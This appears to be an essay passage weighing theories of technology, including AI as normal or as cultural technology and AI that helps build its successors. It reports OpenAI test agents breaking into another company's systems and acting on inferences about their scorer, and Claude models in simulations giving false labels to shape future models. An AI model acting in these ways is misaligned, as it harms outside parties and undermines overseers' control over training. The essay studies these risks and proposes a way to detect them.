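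His view combines parts of the others. People do shape technology, but some of it becomes very hard to change, for reasons that are at least partly social. Hughes's momentum is one of the explanations he cites. Technology also has consequences that nobody can fully foresee. Together these produce a problem that David Collingridge described in 1980. While a technology is new, people can still change it, but they don't know enough about its effects. By the time they do, so much depends on the technology that it is hard to change.

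Van de Poel thinks that constructivists have done the most useful work on AI, such as the European Union's ethics guidelines, but that they overlook two things. First, competition makes AI hard to restrain, because governments and companies invest to avoid falling behind others who are investing for the same reason. This is starting to give AI momentum, and he calls the argument for investing a self-fulfilling prophecy. Second, AI systems can learn from their surroundings in unpredictable ways, so some of their surprises come from the systems themselves, whereas a power network surprised people mostly through how they used it.

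On the co-evolutionary view, people's values may change along with technology, so they cannot serve as a fixed standard for judging it. That makes it hard to tell a reasonable change of mind from reverse adaptation. Van de Poel answers that a new value needs reasons that do not depend on the technology that prompted it. A family that buys an electric iron because it saves an hour's work has such a reason, even if the power company advertised the iron to sell more electricity in the afternoons, when demand was low.

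He admits it is hard to prove that his view describes history better than the others. His view is at least compatible with the power networks, where the same equipment led to different arrangements that later became hard to change.

### AI as normal technology

Two proposals published in 2025 treat AI as a continuation of earlier technology. One is *AI as Normal Technology*, written by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They see AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and they expect its largest effects to take decades. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They explicitly reject technological determinism and "the notion of AI itself as an agent in determining its future".

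Their main argument is that a technology changes society in stages, and that better machines speed up only some of them. Somebody has to turn a new method into products, people have to start using the products, and organisations have to rearrange themselves around them. *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), a conference talk given in July 2026, again uses electricity as the example. It describes factories in which one large steam engine drove every machine through belts and gears. Owners first replaced the steam engine with an electric generator and gained very little. They gained much more when they gave each area its own power and rearranged the building around the assembly line, which took about 40 years and required new ways of training and hiring workers.

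Software development shows a similar delay. Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of a software engineer's work. The rest is deciding what to build, then testing, maintaining and taking responsibility for the result. If a job takes 100 hours and AI makes the coding ten times faster, the 33 hours of coding shrink to about 3, but the whole job still takes about 70.

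Critics have objected to the word "normal" for several reasons. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, interviewer Yascha Mounk says a change on the scale of electricity sounds fairly abnormal to him. The disagreement is mostly about the word, since Narayanan agrees about the scale.

Ethan Zuckerman's objection in Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) is about machines themselves. He sympathises with the "normal technology" essay but thinks that "normal" suggests machines whose behaviour people can understand. When he learned to program, unexpected results came from his own mistakes, and the computer was reliably logical. He contrasts this with a day in May 2025 when Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answered unrelated questions with debunked claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa. The sociologist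 Zeynep Tufekci concluded that somebody had added a badly written instruction to Grok's system prompt. Her evidence was Grok's account of the prompt, which may have been a fabrication. If she was right, though, the fault was a human mistake, like those in Zuckerman's early programs.

Older machines were not always understandable either, as owners knew when their steam engines hunted (repeatedly sped up and slowed down). Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, say that normal does not mean predictable. They point out that cars and social media had effects nobody could have predicted from the technology alone, because the effects depended on how people used it. Ihde makes the same point against the designer fallacy. But this point about use only partly answers Zuckerman, who is worried about surprises in how the machine itself behaves.

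*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply by oliviahelens, makes a better objection. It says that Narayanan and Kapoor infer from AI's gradual effects that it is continuous with past technology, and from that continuity that it is normal. The first inference fails because a slow change can still produce something of a different kind. Slow adoption is evidence about institutions, not about the technology they are adopting. Guns, for instance, took centuries to replace bows in European armies, even though they were a different kind of weapon.

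Adoption figures can't settle whether AI differs in kind, because a slow change can be a change in kind and a fast one can be a change in degree. Rapid progress would therefore not prove the critics' case. Oliviahelens needs a separate argument, and claims that every earlier technology assisted human thought, while AI imitates it and can act on the world "with its mind". But whether a machine has a mind is part of the dispute. Samuel's checkers program also imitated a form of human thought in the 1950s, so imitation alone would put the break decades before today's AI.

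Narayanan and Kapoor can accept the logical point and keep most of their argument. Their essay is mainly about how technology affects society, and they could be right about that even if some AI systems turned out to be agents. They would have to stop describing AI as a tool, but they could still predict that factories and hospitals will change slowly. The break-in at Hugging Face, however, didn't depend on factories or hospitals adopting AI. It happened during a company's own tests and was over within days.

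### AI as a cultural technology

The other proposal goes further and says that today's models are not agents at all. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) compare them with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, all of which let people use information that other people have gathered. A market price sums up a vast number of facts about supply and demand, and a buyer can act on it without knowing any of them. A large model similarly sums up a vast amount of text and images. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application draws on the letters of thousands of earlier applicants and on the judgements of the workers who rated the model's answers.

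Farrell and colleagues think that print and bureaucracy, which changed how people share knowledge and coordinate their decisions, are better guides than electricity to what AI will do.

On their account, an agent can perceive a changing world and act on it, revise its picture of it in light of evidence, and devise new goals. They see no reason in principle why a machine could not do this one day, but in 2025 they said that large models were no more agents than library card catalogues were.

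The comparison with a card catalogue no longer holds in one respect. OpenAI's test agents broke into another company's systems to get what they needed, worked around obstacles, and acted on what they had inferred about the scorer, none of which a catalogue can do. Those are most of the abilities that Farrell and colleagues reserve for agents. It is much less clear whether the agents devised any new goals, since they were mostly trying to pass the test OpenAI had given them.

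A defender could point out that the agents' organisation looked a lot like an office, with assignments, vetoes and signed messages, and that they had presumably learned about offices from human writing. The cultural account may well explain where the agents got their procedures, but it doesn't explain why they used them to attack a company when nobody had asked them to. The two descriptions are also compatible, since companies are social technologies in this sense and people still say that a company tried to enter a market and failed.

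Farrell returns to the question of agency in *Understanding AI as a social technology*, which draws on his co-author Cosma Shalizi. Shalizi suggested in 2010 that the industrial revolution was the "Singularity", the moment when machine intelligence is supposed to transform the world beyond prediction. It produced market systems and bureaucracies that ceaselessly calculate and expand. Shalizi says they have a "drive" to do so, because "purpose" and "agenda" sound too human for systems that do not even think.

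"Drive" is a useful word for a steady direction that nobody has chosen, but it leaves open what keeps the direction steady. Hughes's account of momentum explains this for markets and bureaucracies, since investors, employees and officials each have reasons to keep them growing. It does not obviously explain why an AI agent keeps working towards the same result while its makers sleep. The agent's steadiness comes at least partly from training.

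### AI that helps to build its successors

By 2026 AI was doing much of the work of building AI. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's staff wrote the first versions of Claude by hand, then copied snippets of code from chatbots, and later let coding agents write and edit entire files. In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its software. In September Anthropic reported that Claude, under human supervision, had led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic based these research and development figures on ratings by its own models.

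The limiting case is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds a better system, which then builds a better one again. Narayanan seems to have become more careful about it. O'Reilly quotes him as saying earlier that its arrival would follow the slow patterns of the past. In his July 2026 talk, Narayanan said that the idea of AI as normal technology holds "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs, and gave recursive self-improvement as an example.

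He still doubts that it would quickly transform the world. New medicines, for instance, would still need trials that may involve thousands of patients and last 10 to 15 years. He also thinks people use the term for very different things. At one extreme, a language model suggests small changes to the design of another model, and a program tests them and keeps the ones that work. At the other, AI replaces the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people whose ideas now improve it.

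In September Narayanan responded to Anthropic's figures by arguing that a company can delegate tasks to AI without automating the whole process, and can automate a process without making faster progress. He expects AI to take over any task that people can specify precisely, leaving them the work between those tasks, such as deciding what is worth doing. His group had tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026). Agents did all the engineering for two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had posed the questions rejected both results. Narayanan allows that agents may soon overcome such limits.

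He is glad that people slow the process down, because each point where they have to step in is a chance to check what the AI is doing. "Full" recursive self-improvement would remove those points, and he says this is where the "balance of agency can break". He would rather governments regulate such a closed loop than limit computing power. OpenAI takes a similar position in a passage he quotes. It says that nobody has fully autonomous self-improvement today and warns that people could end up "unable to provide oversight on research processes they no longer understand".

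Even a runaway loop could serve exactly the ends that people gave it, and a weak one could slowly drift away from them, so how fast the loop runs is a separate question. Suppose one improvement, worth 100 units, enables AI to contribute another 15, and those enable another 2.25, and so on. The total levels off at about 118. The loop sustains itself only if each round yields at least as much as the one before. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the writer Ramez Naam estimates that the present loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to do so. In this simplified picture, that means each round now yields between 10 and 20 per cent of the previous one. Naam warns that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be wrong too.

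Bryson thinks the intelligence explosion has already happened and consists of humans with better tools, an especially important one being writing. She calls AI a "corporate output", which firms often use to blur who is accountable. On this view, a researcher who uses Claude to build the next Claude is using one tool to make a better one, as toolmakers always have. That seems right when a person decides what the new tool is for and checks whether it works, but less convincing when Claude does some of the deciding and checking.

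Most of what happens in these companies involves both momentum and directed development. Momentum helps explain why the companies continue, since they have borrowed and spent a great deal, hired people with specialised skills, and face competitors who have done the same. Researchers direct the development of the models by setting a target, testing many versions and keeping those that come closest. Thompson's computer tested and selected circuits in the same way, and the score he had written provided the direction. People still direct the development when they hand more of the testing to Claude, as long as they choose the target.

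The answer to who set a model's ends would change if one model's learned ends began to influence what its successor was like. In simulations by Lynch and colleagues, Claude models gave false labels, apparently to keep future models willing to refuse, which suggests how this could happen. If a model did this in real training work, its successor would have a disposition that no person had decided to give it, and the previous model would have partly set its ends.

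A company could look for this by changing what it asks for. If it asked for less persistent agents, and the models doing the work produced less persistent successors, the company would still be in charge. If the successors kept showing a trait that nobody had asked for, and did so more often as models took over more of the work, there would be reason to suspect the models. But models often learn from text that earlier models wrote, so they might have inherited the trait without any model trying to pass it on. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could tell a model truthfully that its work would affect its successor in some runs and not in others. An inherited habit should appear equally in both, whereas a model that was trying to shape its successor would behave differently when it knew its work would affect that successor.
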